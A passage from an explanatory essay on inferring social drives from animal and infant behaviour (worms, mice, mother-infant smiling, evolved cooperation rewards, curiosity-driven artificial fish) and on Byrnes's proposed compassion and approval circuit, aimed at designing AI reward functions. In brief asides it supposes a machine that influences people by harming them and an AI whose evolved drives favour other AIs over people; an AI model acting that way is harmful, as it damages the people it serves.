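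The weight of 2.2 reflects both the strength of the drive and how carefully the infant chooses, because the formula has no separate term for carelessness. An infant that wants company badly but chooses carelessly would behave like one that wants it mildly and chooses with care. Researchers can compare two weights in the same animal, but a larger weight in one animal than in another could mean a stronger drive or fewer mistakes.

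A reward function with enough features can fit chance details of one afternoon's recording, and it will then predict the next afternoon's behavior badly. Testing on new recordings protects against this, but no amount of testing in the same surroundings will distinguish the company reward from the parting reward.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, raised the roundworm *C. elegans* at 20°C, either with plenty of food or with none. They then put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a food-free plate that grew steadily warmer from one side to the other, and tracked them for an hour.

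A worm can't tell where it is on the plate, so the researchers described its situation by the temperature and its rate of change. They also assumed that a worm tends to keep crawling in the same direction and that turning carries a penalty. Without this assumption, they might have mistaken momentum for a preference.

The researchers tested this description by dividing the recordings into nine parts, fitting the model to eight and predicting the ninth, and repeating this for each part. For fed worms, temperature and its rate of change together predicted movements better than temperature alone (P = 0.0002). Researchers can use such a fit to choose between candidate triggers, provided they have thought of the right one.

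Fed worms headed for 20°C, favoring warming when they were too cold and cooling when too warm. They also tended to crawl along lines of constant temperature. Starved worms avoided 20°C without using the rate of temperature change, but they still followed lines of constant temperature. When the researchers removed the AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature, fed worms moved toward the cold.

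A fed worm prefers the temperature it grew up at, so its genes could not have specified 20°C as the right one. The reward that the fit assigns to 20°C is therefore at least partly learned. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that worms learn to head for a temperature by associating it with food, while the tendency to follow lines of constant temperature could be innate. This is a hypothesis based on which tendency survived starvation, not a result of the fit.

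The comparison also doesn't show how hunger changes the drive. The starved worms were hungry, but they had also learned that 20°C came without food, and either could explain why they left. Feeding worms at 20°C and then starving them at another temperature just before the test would help to separate the two explanations.

### Mice whose goals change

Researchers can treat a worm's reward function as fixed over an hour, but a mouse's changes over a night as it gets thirsty, drinks, tires and returns home. Ashwood and colleagues therefore describe a mouse's reward as a weighted mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place in the environment. The weights drift slowly over time.

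They fitted this model to existing recordings of two groups of ten mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. One group had been deprived of water and could drink at a port at the end of one passage. The other had not been deprived and had no port. For the thirsty mice, the best fit had one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded home. For the other group, it included a map for exploring.

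These maps are easy to interpret, but a map may not correspond to a drive, because the number of maps that best predicts behavior may not be the number of drives. Ashwood and colleagues simulated a world with exactly two maps, and a model with three predicted new trajectories just as well as a model with two. They reported the two-map version so that they could compare it with the true maps. This comparison isn't possible for a real mouse, because its true maps are unknown.

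Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, argue that a mouse's goals switch abruptly instead of drifting. Their model predicted behavior in the same labyrinth better than the model with drifting goals. It also did better in a simpler simulated world when both models had a single, unchanging goal, so part of its advantage comes from a better way of computing the reward. Zhu and colleagues let the researcher choose the number of goals based on how detailed a description they want. This is reasonable for describing behavior, but it doesn't tell a designer how many drives a mouse has.

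In both models, reward depends only on the mouse's current location. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this in two ways. First, the chance of switching to a new goal depends on the mouse's location as well as its current goal. A mouse still beside the water port after drinking will probably do something else next, while one far from the port has probably been away for a while and may be thirsty again. Second, the reward within each goal can also depend on the last few places the mouse visited. This model outperformed versions without history on two sets of recordings from real animals.

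In models of social drives, a reward function that depends on history can treat being left differently from being alone, but it also makes the parting reward possible again. Better prediction shows that history affects what animals do, but not whether it changes what they find rewarding or only what they expect to happen next.

Location is also a rough substitute for thirst. A specification of the drive to drink should include how water becomes more rewarding as the body dries out. But the model of Ke and colleagues has a water-seeking goal that switches on and off, because the recordings include the mouse's location but not how much water was in its blood. If researchers weighed the mice or measured how much they drank, they could make the weight on water depend directly on the mouse's bodily state.

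### Mothers, infants and a robot

The most relevant human study, *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile* (Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan, 2015), used recordings of 13 mother-infant pairs who played face to face every week while the infants were between 4 and 17 weeks old. The researchers analyzed only the periods when the infant was looking at its mother and could therefore see her smile.

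At any moment, both mother and infant may be smiling, only the mother, only the infant, or neither. The researchers treated each of these four states as a possible goal. To find an infant's goal, they built a model of how its mother's smiles responded to the infant's. They then calculated how an infant who wanted to spend as much time as possible in each state should time its smiles, and compared this with what the infant did. They repeated the analysis with the roles reversed to find the mother's goal. The table shows how many mothers and infants had each state as their most probable goal.

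| Most probable goal | Mothers | Infants |
|---|---|---|
| Both smile | 10 | 1 |
| Only the mother smiles | 2 | 11 |
| Only the infant smiles | 1 | 0 |
| Neither smiles | 0 | 1 |

If an infant's goal is mother-only smiling, in which the mother smiles and the infant does not, it does better by smiling now and then than by never smiling, because a mother who smiles alone tends to stop after a few seconds. When infants had just stopped smiling and their mothers had not, the infants were most likely to smile again after about one second. Ruvolo and colleagues found that this timing suited the goal of mother-only smiling.

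They then programmed the infants' strategy into Diego-San, a robot with a childlike face that could detect and produce smiles. Each of 32 students spent three minutes with the robot under each of four programs. One used the infants' strategy, one copied the student's expression, and one combined the infants' strategy with extra copying. The fourth replayed the smiles that the infant program had produced for the previous student. The students spent more time smiling while the robot was not smiling under the infant program than under any other.

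The replay is the most useful comparison because it contained the same pattern of smiles as the infant program. The amount of smiling therefore can't explain the difference, and the robot's smiles had to respond to the student to produce it. The experiment shows that the strategy produces adult-only smiling, but not that infants use it for that purpose. A robot programmed with a person's sneezes would also make adults say "bless you", even though people don't sneeze to get that response.

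The right reward function may also not be among the four candidates. Each candidate rewards exactly one state, so an infant that wants only its mother to smile gets nothing when they smile together. An infant might instead get a reward of 1 whenever its mother smiles, while its own smile subtracts 0.5 because of the effort or excitement involved. The reward would then be 1 when only the mother smiles, 0.5 when both smile, 0 when neither smiles and −0.5 when only the infant smiles. This infant might time its smiles in much the same way as the first, but it would enjoy smiling together. A designer would build quite different machines from the two descriptions. Ruvolo and colleagues mention that infants might want to change the mother's expression or get a particular kind of smile from her, and they don't claim that infants are aware of any goal.

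*Smiling in time* (Salvadori, Messinger and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, recorded 58 infants at four and eight months with their mother, their father and a female stranger. When both partners were smiling, infants stopped at about eight times the rate that adults did. Infants may prefer that only the adult smiles, but the researchers suggest another possibility, that smiling together may be so exciting that infants stop to calm down. The mother's continued smile would then be a side effect.

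The strangers in this study held a smile longer than mothers did when the infant wasn't smiling back, and infants returned strangers' smiles at a rate about 23 percent lower than they returned their mothers'. The mother-only goal could explain this, since an infant has less need to smile at someone who will keep smiling anyway, but so could unfamiliarity. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask mothers to hold a smile for a minute on some days and to smile only when smiled at on others. An infant that smiles to keep its mother smiling should gradually smile less on the days she holds her smile, while one that is regulating its excitement should keep starting and stopping.

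None of these fits shows that the reward is innate. By 17 weeks, an infant has often seen its mother smile just before feeding, playing and cuddling. The infants' timing also depends on knowing how long their mothers keep smiling, which they must have learned. The reward from a smiling face may be innate, but the study's choice of four goals took that face as given.

### Two animals at once

Ruvolo and colleagues could analyze one partner at a time because each state was so simple. A social animal's behavior generally depends on both its own preferences and what it expects its partner to do. A mouse might approach another because it likes company, or because it expects the other mouse to find food.

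*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers a separate reward function for each animal from recordings alone. For every action an animal could take, the method estimates how much of each rewarding feature the animal would go on to experience, averaged over what its partner usually does. The action's value is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the animal's weight for that feature. The method adjusts the features and weights until the recorded actions have higher values than sampled alternatives, while requiring the values to be consistent from one moment to the next.

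To separate preference from expectation, the method assumes that each animal predicts its partner about as well as the recordings would allow. If a mouse wrongly expected its partner to follow it, the method would have to account for the resulting behavior by changing its estimate of the mouse's reward. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work.

They tested the method on three simulated games in which they knew the true rewards. When agents could move freely instead of choosing from a short list of moves, the correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.34, for an agent trying to keep an opponent away from a target, to 0.83, in a cooperative game in which two agents spread out to cover two landmarks. Squaring these correlations shows that the inferred reward accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in the true reward in the first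 case and 69 percent in the second.

In another game, each agent could collect a private gem worth 1, or both could collect a shared gem worth 6. Agents that used the inferred values earned slightly more than the experts they were imitating, but the correlation between the inferred and true rewards was only about 0.65. A designer who tested a copied drive only by checking that the machine behaved well would have missed this error.

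Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of five pairs of mice. Both mice in a pair had to go to the same reward zone to get a reward, and with training, one came to lead and the other to follow. The leader's inferred reward depended mostly on its own location, while the follower's depended more on being close to the leader. Followers valued closeness more than leaders did (P = 0.026).

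Staying close to the leader was how a follower got its reward, so even a mouse with no interest in company would have learned to do it. The difference between leaders and followers therefore doesn't show that followers like company more. It could also come partly from the features used in the fit. To limit the number of possible rewards, the researchers allowed only three separate components: the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The actual reward depended on both mice being in the same zone, a combination that three separate components can only approximate. The fit may have approximated this same reward by position for the mouse that went first and by distance for the mouse that went second.

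Zhang and colleagues look for rewards that are compatible with the behavior and do not claim to recover the true ones. Researchers could test whether the followers' preference is social by training a mouse to follow a moving block that goes to the right zone as reliably as a leader does. If the inferred reward for being close to the block were as large as the reward for being close to a leader, the preference would have little to do with company.

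### From fitted rewards to innate drives

A fitted reward function summarizes what an animal currently works for. To infer an innate drive from it, a researcher has to separate out what the animal has learned, and the recordings so far help little with that. Ke and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred reward maps for rats before and after training and found that they had changed. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred how the rewards of mice changed as they learned a labyrinth with cues. Their models also predicted actions left out of the fit. A few days in a labyrinth don't alter a mouse's genes, so at least the part of the reward that changed must be learned. The part that stayed the same is a better candidate for an innate drive, although a mouse that arrives in the laboratory as an adult has already learned a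 lot.

The choice of features is harder to avoid. Researchers can compare temperature with its rate of change only if they think to include both. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, reduce this dependence by having a computer learn features from how animals' actions change their situation. The reward is then a weighted sum of those features, but so far they can calculate it only when the situations and actions form a limited set, such as positions in a maze. The computer can also learn features only from what the researchers recorded. Mice communicate partly by smell and by calls too high for humans to hear, and a camera records neither. In humans, the missing features would include most of what makes Rita's remark insulting.

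Recordings also contain little evidence about situations the animal never entered. Zhang and colleagues warn that the rewards inferred for those situations depend largely on the method's built-in assumptions, such as that the reward function is smooth. In their mouse data, very short distances between the two animals were rare. We therefore know that followers liked to be near leaders, but not much about whether they would have liked to be pressed against them all day. A machine with the same reward function and no need to eat might try to stay that close all the time.

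Filling some of these gaps requires animals raised under different conditions rather than better mathematics. Researchers could raise two groups of mice from birth so that being near a littermate predicts food for one group and nothing for the other. They would then look for a single reward function that, combined with a model of learning, reproduces how both groups develop. A value that appears in only one group is probably learned, while one that appears in both is more likely to be innate. However, both groups could still learn the same value from experiences they share, such as warmth and milk.

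*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, lists inferring the brain's loss and reward functions from behavior and brain recordings as one possible route to safer AI. The methods that Jha's and Zhang's groups published in autumn 2026 infer rewards from behavior alone, but both groups intend them for studying the brain. If two reward functions fit the behavior equally well, researchers could test which one better predicts the activity of a group of neurons.

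To tell the company reward from the parting reward, researchers would need to record a neural signal that carries the reward itself, before the brain compares it with the reward it expected. Dopamine neurons are the obvious candidates, but neuroscientists have linked their activity to prediction error. Researchers could not use even a perfect recording of that signal to tell the two rewards apart, just as they could not use crying that follows prediction error.

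## Simulated evolution and simulated upbringing

Researchers can infer a reward function from recordings of an animal's behavior. They can also test a candidate reward function by putting it in a learning program, training the program in a simulated copy of the animal's surroundings, and comparing the behavior that develops with the animal's. This is a stricter test than fitting adult behavior, because the program's behaviors also have to appear in the right order.

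The result of a simulation depends on the reward function, the learning algorithm and the upbringing. If the program behaves like the animal, that combination is enough to produce the behavior, but the animal may produce it another way. If the program behaves differently, any of the three could be wrong.

### Searching for the best reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulated lives to ask which reward function evolution should favor. They distinguish fitness, which is a score for a whole life, from reward, which the agent learns from at each step. For a given learner, the optimal reward function is

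r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

Here h is the history of one life in which the agent learns from r, in an environment drawn at random from those it might be born into, and F(h) is the fitness of that life.

The obvious candidate for r* is a reward for whatever raises fitness. To test it, Singh and colleagues built a world of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. Each meal raised fitness by 1. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with a 10 percent chance at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst.

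Many of these functions led to more meals over a life of 75,000 steps than the best function that ignored thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, and large rewards for having just eaten. It therefore penalized thirst itself, although fitness depended only on food. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and some agents with a stronger drive to drink were rarely thirsty but ate too little.

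In a second world, the food was prey kept in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the prey escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening even an empty box relatively rewarding. Agents with this reward played with the boxes in the first half of their lives and were ready to eat when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to learn then how to use the boxes.

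Someone who watched only the first half of such a life could correctly infer a reward for opening boxes, but not why it evolved. It would be easy to miss this reward knowing only that food mattered for fitness.

A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much the best reward depends on the learner. An agent looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the agent can see it only from the same square. The agent plans as if its current observation told it everything relevant, so it doesn't keep track of which corridors it has already checked. Its reward is

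reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards novelty. It is 0.5 for an action last taken 2 steps ago and 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago.

| Reward function | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on novelty (b) | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
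| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward (moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agents rewarded only for eating did worse than agents that moved at random, because they expected food where they had found it before and got stuck. A reward for novelty compensated for this faulty model of the world. Singh and colleagues consider such compensation a major function of rewards that are only distantly related to fitness. A reward for fitness alone would be enough if agents learned well enough and lived long enough in a stable world.

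These simulations help explain why some useful things would have their own drives and others would not, a question Byrnes's account of social drives left open. In the simulations, a separate reward helps when something is useful in every environment and the learner would otherwise discover its value too late or not at all. Thirst meets this condition, but the location of water doesn't, because it differs from life to life. Having allies plausibly meets it for humans, since the benefits are large and slow to arrive. To confirm this with a simulation, however, researchers would need to know how well our ancestors' children learned.

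The worm world also gives designers a reason to be cautious about copying evolved drives. A machine that remembered which corridors it had checked would not need as large a reward for novelty, and might waste time on pointless variety if it had one. Some human drives may similarly compensate for limitations that a machine doesn't share.

Trying every combination of rewards is practical only when the reward depends on a few features. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* instead describes how to evolve reward functions as small programs, keeping those that help an agent learn.

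### Evolving a reward for cooperation

The agents in these worlds live alone, but Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved social rewards for groups of five agents playing two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean up waste, which brings the cleaner no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick as fast as they can soon strip the orchard. Each agent's reward was its own score plus a social term, which a tiny neural network calculated from every player's recent rewards. The agents learned as they played, while the social term evolved more slowly over many games.

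Without a social term, the agents ended up with no apples in Cleanup. They did no better when each agent had its own social term, selected by its own score, and played with random partners. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent forgoes 3 apples to clean, and that the cleaning produces 2 extra apples for each of the five players, including the cleaner. The group gains 7 apples, but the cleaner loses 1 while each of the others gains 2. Selection on individual scores therefore removes any social term that makes an agent clean.

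Wang and colleagues found two ways around this. The first was to match cooperative agents with each other, so that the benefits of cooperation went mainly to other cooperators, as they do among relatives under Hamilton's rule. Matching worked only when the agents also had social terms. The second was to give all five players the same social term and select it by the group's total score. This worked about as well, even with random partners.

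The two games produced different social terms, so even in worlds this simple there was no single reward function for cooperation. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find it rewarding when others got apples. In Harvest, the evolved network had two parts with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to stop each other from taking too much.

The evolved terms specify the sign and strength of a social reward but not what triggers it, because the agents had perfect information about what the others earned. A brain has to infer how someone else is doing from evidence such as their face. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the agents' perfect information with noisy signals, like smiles and frowns. The agents also shared the same social term, which rules out the free riders that individual selection would favor. It is unclear how closely anything in human evolution resembled this.

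Later researchers found other ways to make agents cooperate. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing what other agents did, and groups earned more in both Cleanup and Harvest. In 2020 Jiachen Yang and colleagues let agents learn to reward each other, which led to an efficient division of labor in a small version of Cleanup. An observer who saw only that the agents cooperated could not tell whether they were rewarded for the apples others collected or for their own influence. The difference would matter in a machine that could influence people more easily by harming them than by helping them.

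### Fish raised on curiosity

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University compares animals with programs raised in virtual copies of the animals' surroundings. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) gave each artificial fish a forward-facing camera and two neural networks. In the main version, one network predicts what the fish will see after each movement, and its prediction error is the reward. The other learns to choose movements that increase this reward. The fish are curious in the sense that they seek out what they can't yet predict, but nothing in the reward function refers to other fish. The researchers tested four versions of curiosity.

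They first compared the artificial fish with real zebrafish that Hinz and de Polavieja had studied. Young zebrafish swim closer together as they mature, and a simple rule describes how they turn. If a fish has N₁ neighbors on its left and N₂ on its right, then

probability of turning left = p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × 1/2

Here p is the share of the time the fish responds to its neighbors. It rose from 0.01 at 6 days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with two neighbors on its left and one on its right would therefore turn left about 59 percent of the time.

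McGraw and colleagues trained 20 artificial fish together for 2 million steps and saved their networks at 20 points, to match 20 days of data from the real fish. The artificial fish also came to swim closer together and turn toward each other more often. All four versions of curiosity produced values of p at least as high as those of adult zebrafish, although the researchers had not fitted the model to real fish behavior.

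The second comparison concerned which fish they preferred. Engeszer and colleagues had raised zebrafish for several months with companions of one of two color patterns. The fish later spent about 62 percent of their time near the familiar pattern, regardless of which pattern they had themselves. McGraw and colleagues raised four orange fish in one virtual cup and four blue fish in another. They then turned off learning and let each fish choose between an orange shoal and a blue one. Most spent nearly all their time with the color they had grown up with. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and fish whose curiosity reward was a thousandth as strong generally didn't develop one.

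The researchers suggest that curiosity leads to a preference for the familiar because companions are the least predictable things in a young fish's surroundings, so a curious fish learns to keep them in view. When learning stops, that habit remains. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, had already used curiosity to produce grouping in artificial agents modeled on newborn birds, provided that learning stopped after a critical period. If learning had continued, the familiar fish would presumably have become predictable and less rewarding, and the new color might have become more attractive.

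The artificial fish show that behavior can look like a social instinct even when no social drive produces it. They group early and without being taught, and they favor their own group, but their attraction to other fish is a value they learned through curiosity. If researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to the fish's movements, using closeness to other fish as a feature, they would probably infer a reward for company that the fish don't have.

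### Where curiosity falls short

McGraw and colleagues speculate that special mechanisms for social behavior never had to evolve, because general learning mechanisms would produce the behavior anyway. They acknowledge that they have shown curiosity to be sufficient, not necessary. Their artificial fish also had no other needs, such as hunger, which may be why they were more social than real ones. Among the smaller differences, artificial fish turned more readily toward three fish than toward one, while zebrafish did not.

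The speculation fits other animals less well. Newly hatched chicks prefer a hen's head and the movement of a walking animal before they could have learned that either is interesting. Harlow's infant monkeys clung to a cloth mother that never moved and so must have been among the most predictable things in the cage.

The same laboratory's work with chicks gives some support for this. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used data from chicks raised for a week with a single virtual object, which rocked back and forth on a screen every six seconds. All the chicks imprinted on the object, and on average they spent 88 percent of their time near it when the other screen was blank. The researchers then raised 312 machines driven by curiosity in virtual copies of the chambers. Only 37 percent of the machines imprinted, and they averaged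 59 percent of their time near the object. With one of the three kinds of curiosity, the average was 50 percent, which is the chance level.

One possible reason is that a rocking object soon becomes predictable, while another fish does not. If so, the chicks must have had some other reason to stay near the object. But the machines also learned to see differently from the chicks. About 87 percent of the chicks recognized their object from new angles, compared with 5 percent of the machines, so some machines may have failed to imprint because they saw the object differently.

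A better test would be to raise real and artificial fish with calm companions and an inanimate object that moves erratically, then let them choose between the two. If curiosity explains their behavior, both kinds of fish should prefer the object because it is less predictable. If the real fish preferred their companions, they would probably have a social drive, or at least an inborn detector that directs their attention to other fish.

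Researchers could also combine this work with the search for optimal rewards. They could give artificial fish a reward with separate weights for curiosity, food and company, add predators to the tank, and search for the weights that let the most fish survive. If the best weight on company were zero, this would support the speculation that evolution didn't need a social drive. A clearly positive weight would suggest that curiosity alone works too slowly or leaves the fish too easily distracted.

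### Would simulated evolution produce human drives?

Byrnes thinks programmers who simulated evolution instead of reverse-engineering the brain would probably fail to reproduce human social drives, even if selection produced those drives in humans. Drives such as revenge and a sense of fairness, he argues, suit life in small, highly social groups of hunter-gatherers, and he sees no reason why selecting an AI for inventing better solar cells would favor them. He also points out that people with unusually weak social drives can be very competent. If the search did produce something like human drives, the AI might direct them at the other AIs in the simulation and not at people.

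A reader who debated this with Byrnes thinks humans have fewer innate social drives than Byrnes supposes. The reader thinks the main drives are curiosity and empowerment, which is roughly a drive to increase one's control over what happens next. More knowledge and control make almost any goal easier to achieve, so any capable learner would need similar drives. Status-seeking would then follow from a desire for control in a world full of other people, and revenge would come from anger combined with planning.

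Some evidence about infants fits this view. Babies become upset when their mother's face goes still, which would make sense if they liked being able to affect her. But as Byrnes points out, the view doesn't easily explain why people seek revenge even when it ruins everything else they want. The reader's answer, and the only one available, is that anger is innate. The reader also accepts that altruism and empathy have an innate component, which designers would have to include deliberately. Byrnes and the reader therefore disagree much more about status and pride than about compassion.

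Byrnes would include curiosity in the simplest reward function for a powerful AI, but would add a drive to pay attention to humans, because a curious agent might otherwise spend its time on pebbles, or on endlessly complex patterns that it generates in its own head. The artificial fish didn't have this problem, even in a virtual ocean with drifting particles and shifting light. But they couldn't generate patterns in their heads, and little else around them was as unpredictable as another fish.

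The cooperation games mostly support Byrnes. The evolved rewards depended on the game and on whether selection acted on individuals or groups, so a simulation would have to reproduce the relevant features of human prehistory, and nobody knows which those are. The fish experiments support the reader's view on grouping, but they also lend some support to Byrnes's worry about whom the AI would care for, since most of the artificial fish preferred the color they had grown up with. The zebrafish results are more encouraging, because the fish preferred their companions' pattern even when it differed from their own. An AI raised among people might likewise come to prefer people. The reader expects this to work if the simulation contains realistic humans.

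A preference for being near people falls far short of compassion. An artificial fish learns to keep its companions in view because it can't predict them, so an injured companion that moved erratically could hold its attention better than a healthy one.

Simulations could also test Byrnes's own proposal, in which a few crude inborn detectors train a learner to respond to the right things. Gunnar Zarncke replied to him that he and two collaborators had started to simulate "instinct-cued learning" in a toy world. They had been compiling a list of candidate human instincts and wanted to show that it was more than speculation by implementing it. His message describes a plan and reports no results. An informative version would compare agents that have both curiosity and a detector for other agents with agents that have only one of them, and keep all the agents learning throughout. If the detector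 matters, the agents that have it should stay interested in their companions after those companions have become predictable.

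## A worked attempt: compassion and the wish for approval

Researchers have to write a proposed social drive down as a rule before they can test it in a simulation. Byrnes has tried to do this for compassion and the wish for approval. He began with the wish for approval, and had to decide whether it was innate.

### Is the wish to be liked innate?

In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, a post last updated in June 2026, Byrnes firmly rejects, for several reasons, what he calls "convergent learning" as an alternative to an innate drive to be liked. Under convergent learning, people have similar learning algorithms and similar enough lives that they might all discover that good things happen when others like them.

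Children seek approval early and reliably, but a child old enough to show off has also had time to learn to seek it. Byrnes also mentions his nine-year-old son, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolized him. The boy could have learned this preference too, because his parents, unlike the four-year-old, controlled his meals and pocket money.

Another reason is that the wish seems to be universal. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, see it in the effort people put into their appearance, their achievements and fitting in. If some cultures lacked the wish, it would be unlikely to come directly from an innate drive. But as Byrnes acknowledges, the wish could be universal and still be learned, because children everywhere depend on adults who treat them better when pleased.

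Byrnes also argues that people can't stop caring about approval even when nothing else depends on it. A learned value should fade once it stops predicting reward. Suppose a child has learned to value a compliment at 10, and each compliment that brings no other benefit lowers this value by a tenth. After 50 such compliments, the value is about 0.05. Most adults have received many more compliments that brought nothing else, and they still enjoy them. But if one compliment in five brings a benefit worth 50, the average benefit is 10 and the learned value stays near 10. The best evidence would come from compliments that people know can't lead to anything, such as one from a stranger who is about to get off the train.

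People also differ widely in how much they care about being liked. Byrnes takes this as evidence for a drive whose strength varies, because if caring about approval were a learned habit that benefits everyone, everyone should learn it. But the benefits may be unequal. A charming child gets more out of pleasing adults than an awkward one, and may learn to want their approval more.

In 2025 Byrnes added an argument based on how he thinks the brain learns. In his view, people want something either because an innate reward regularly follows it within about a second, or because they have a further goal in mind, as when someone goes upstairs to get a sweater. People enjoy admiration without thinking about its later benefits, so he concludes that it must bring an innate reward almost immediately. This would be strong evidence if he is right about learning, but in standard reinforcement learning,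 value can pass back along a chain of many steps, which is how a child can come to like the street that leads to a bakery.

These arguments make it plausible that the wish to be liked has an innate basis, but they don't show that the innate drive is aimed at being liked. The artificial fish driven by curiosity sought company without having a drive for company. Byrnes no longer believes in a separate drive to feel liked, and now thinks the wish comes from the same circuit as compassion.

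### From a face to an echo

Byrnes proposed this circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which he revised as a preprint in May 2026. The circuit starts with crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, human voices, human gait, touch and so on. Any of them can switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species), or the person signal for short. He is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals have innate behaviors toward their own species, such as mating and parenting.

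Detectors can't explain why people care about a friend in another city, so the next part is a predictor that learns which of the brain's concepts occur together with the person signal. Its output can switch the signal on, for example when you read a message from the friend. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders to explain why the reward has to depend on the predictor too. If the reward depended only on a spider detector, closing your eyes would bring relief every time, and you would learn that unseen spiders are harmless.

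The circuit also needs information about how the other person feels. Suppose your boss, Zoe, is a tyrant. You tense up when she approaches, whether or not she is tense herself, so your own tension is a poor guide to hers. Byrnes therefore proposes two predictors of tension. One uses what you see and learns that Zoe makes you tense. The other uses your cortex's concepts of feelings, and learns only while you are paying attention to your own body. It learns that your body is tense when your concept of tension is active.

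When you notice Zoe, the following happens within a fraction of a second:

1. The person signal comes on, and your attention moves to Zoe and away from your own body.
2. Your concepts of feelings are now free to settle on whatever fits Zoe. If she looks stressed, your concept of stress becomes active.
3. The second predictor responds as it would if you were stressed yourself.
4. Because the person signal is on, the circuit treats this response as information about Zoe's feelings, not yours.
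5. The second predictor isn't learning at that moment, so it doesn't find out that your own body is calm and stop responding to Zoe's stress.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, but he thinks even that name may overstate it, because you only need to have learned that people who look or act like Zoe are stressed, not to take her perspective. The echo therefore doesn't require the inborn match between other people's bodies and your own that researchers looked for in newborn imitation.

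The echo carries only feelings, because an inborn circuit can use a signal for pleasure or fear but couldn't use the information that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. The version that matters most for compassion carries pleasure and displeasure in general. This would fit the finding that people who have never felt physical pain can still respond to it in others.

### The rule

Two more quantities turn the echo into a reward. One is a setting that runs from enemy to friend. The other is how high the stakes feel, which Byrnes identifies with a brief jump in bodily arousal when you notice the person. You may feel equally warm toward your neighbor and your boss, but your boss's mood affects you more because the stakes feel higher.

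Byrnes draws the circuit as a series of diagrams. A simplified version in pseudocode is:

```
if the person signal is on:
    shift attention away from own body for a moment
    echo   = output of the feeling predictor   (-10 to +10)
    reward = stakes × friendliness × echo      (friendliness: -1 to +1)
```

With invented numbers, it gives these results:

| Situation | Stakes | Friendliness | Echo | Reward |
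|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is in pain | 1 | 0.8 | −5 | −4 |
| A rival is in pain | 1 | −0.6 | −5 | +3 |
| A friend praises you | 2 | 0.8 | +5 | +8 |

A friend's pain feels unpleasant, while a rival's pain feels pleasant because negative friendliness reverses the sign of the response. Multiplication is probably too simple a model, since Byrnes suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, much as those for hunger and fullness do.

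Byrnes argues that the rule would make you want your friend's approval, even though it doesn't refer to you, because the circuit is most active when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or calls out to you. At those moments, they are nearly always thinking about you. Suppose the stakes are 0.2 when you see your friend looking pleased across a room, and 2 when she looks pleased while facing you. The reward is 0.8 in the first case and 8 in the second, so you will learn to want her to be pleased with you much more than you want her to be pleased in general.

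This makes it harder to use medical conditions to tell whether two drives share a reward. On Byrnes's account, concern for approval and compassion depend on one circuit, but a person who responds weakly to people at a distance and strongly to eye contact could still care a great deal about approval and very little about others' suffering. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern, because they notice people in the background but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He also predicts, but has not checked, that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion.

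The rule also implies that talking to a friend who looks you in the eye and cries about her dog could be as unpleasant as talking to her when she is equally upset with you, because the echo and the stakes could be the same. Most people would probably find the second conversation worse. Byrnes could say that a friend's anger raises the stakes, and researchers could test this by measuring arousal in both conversations.

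### Four rewards

The circuit's rewards fall into four groups, depending on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

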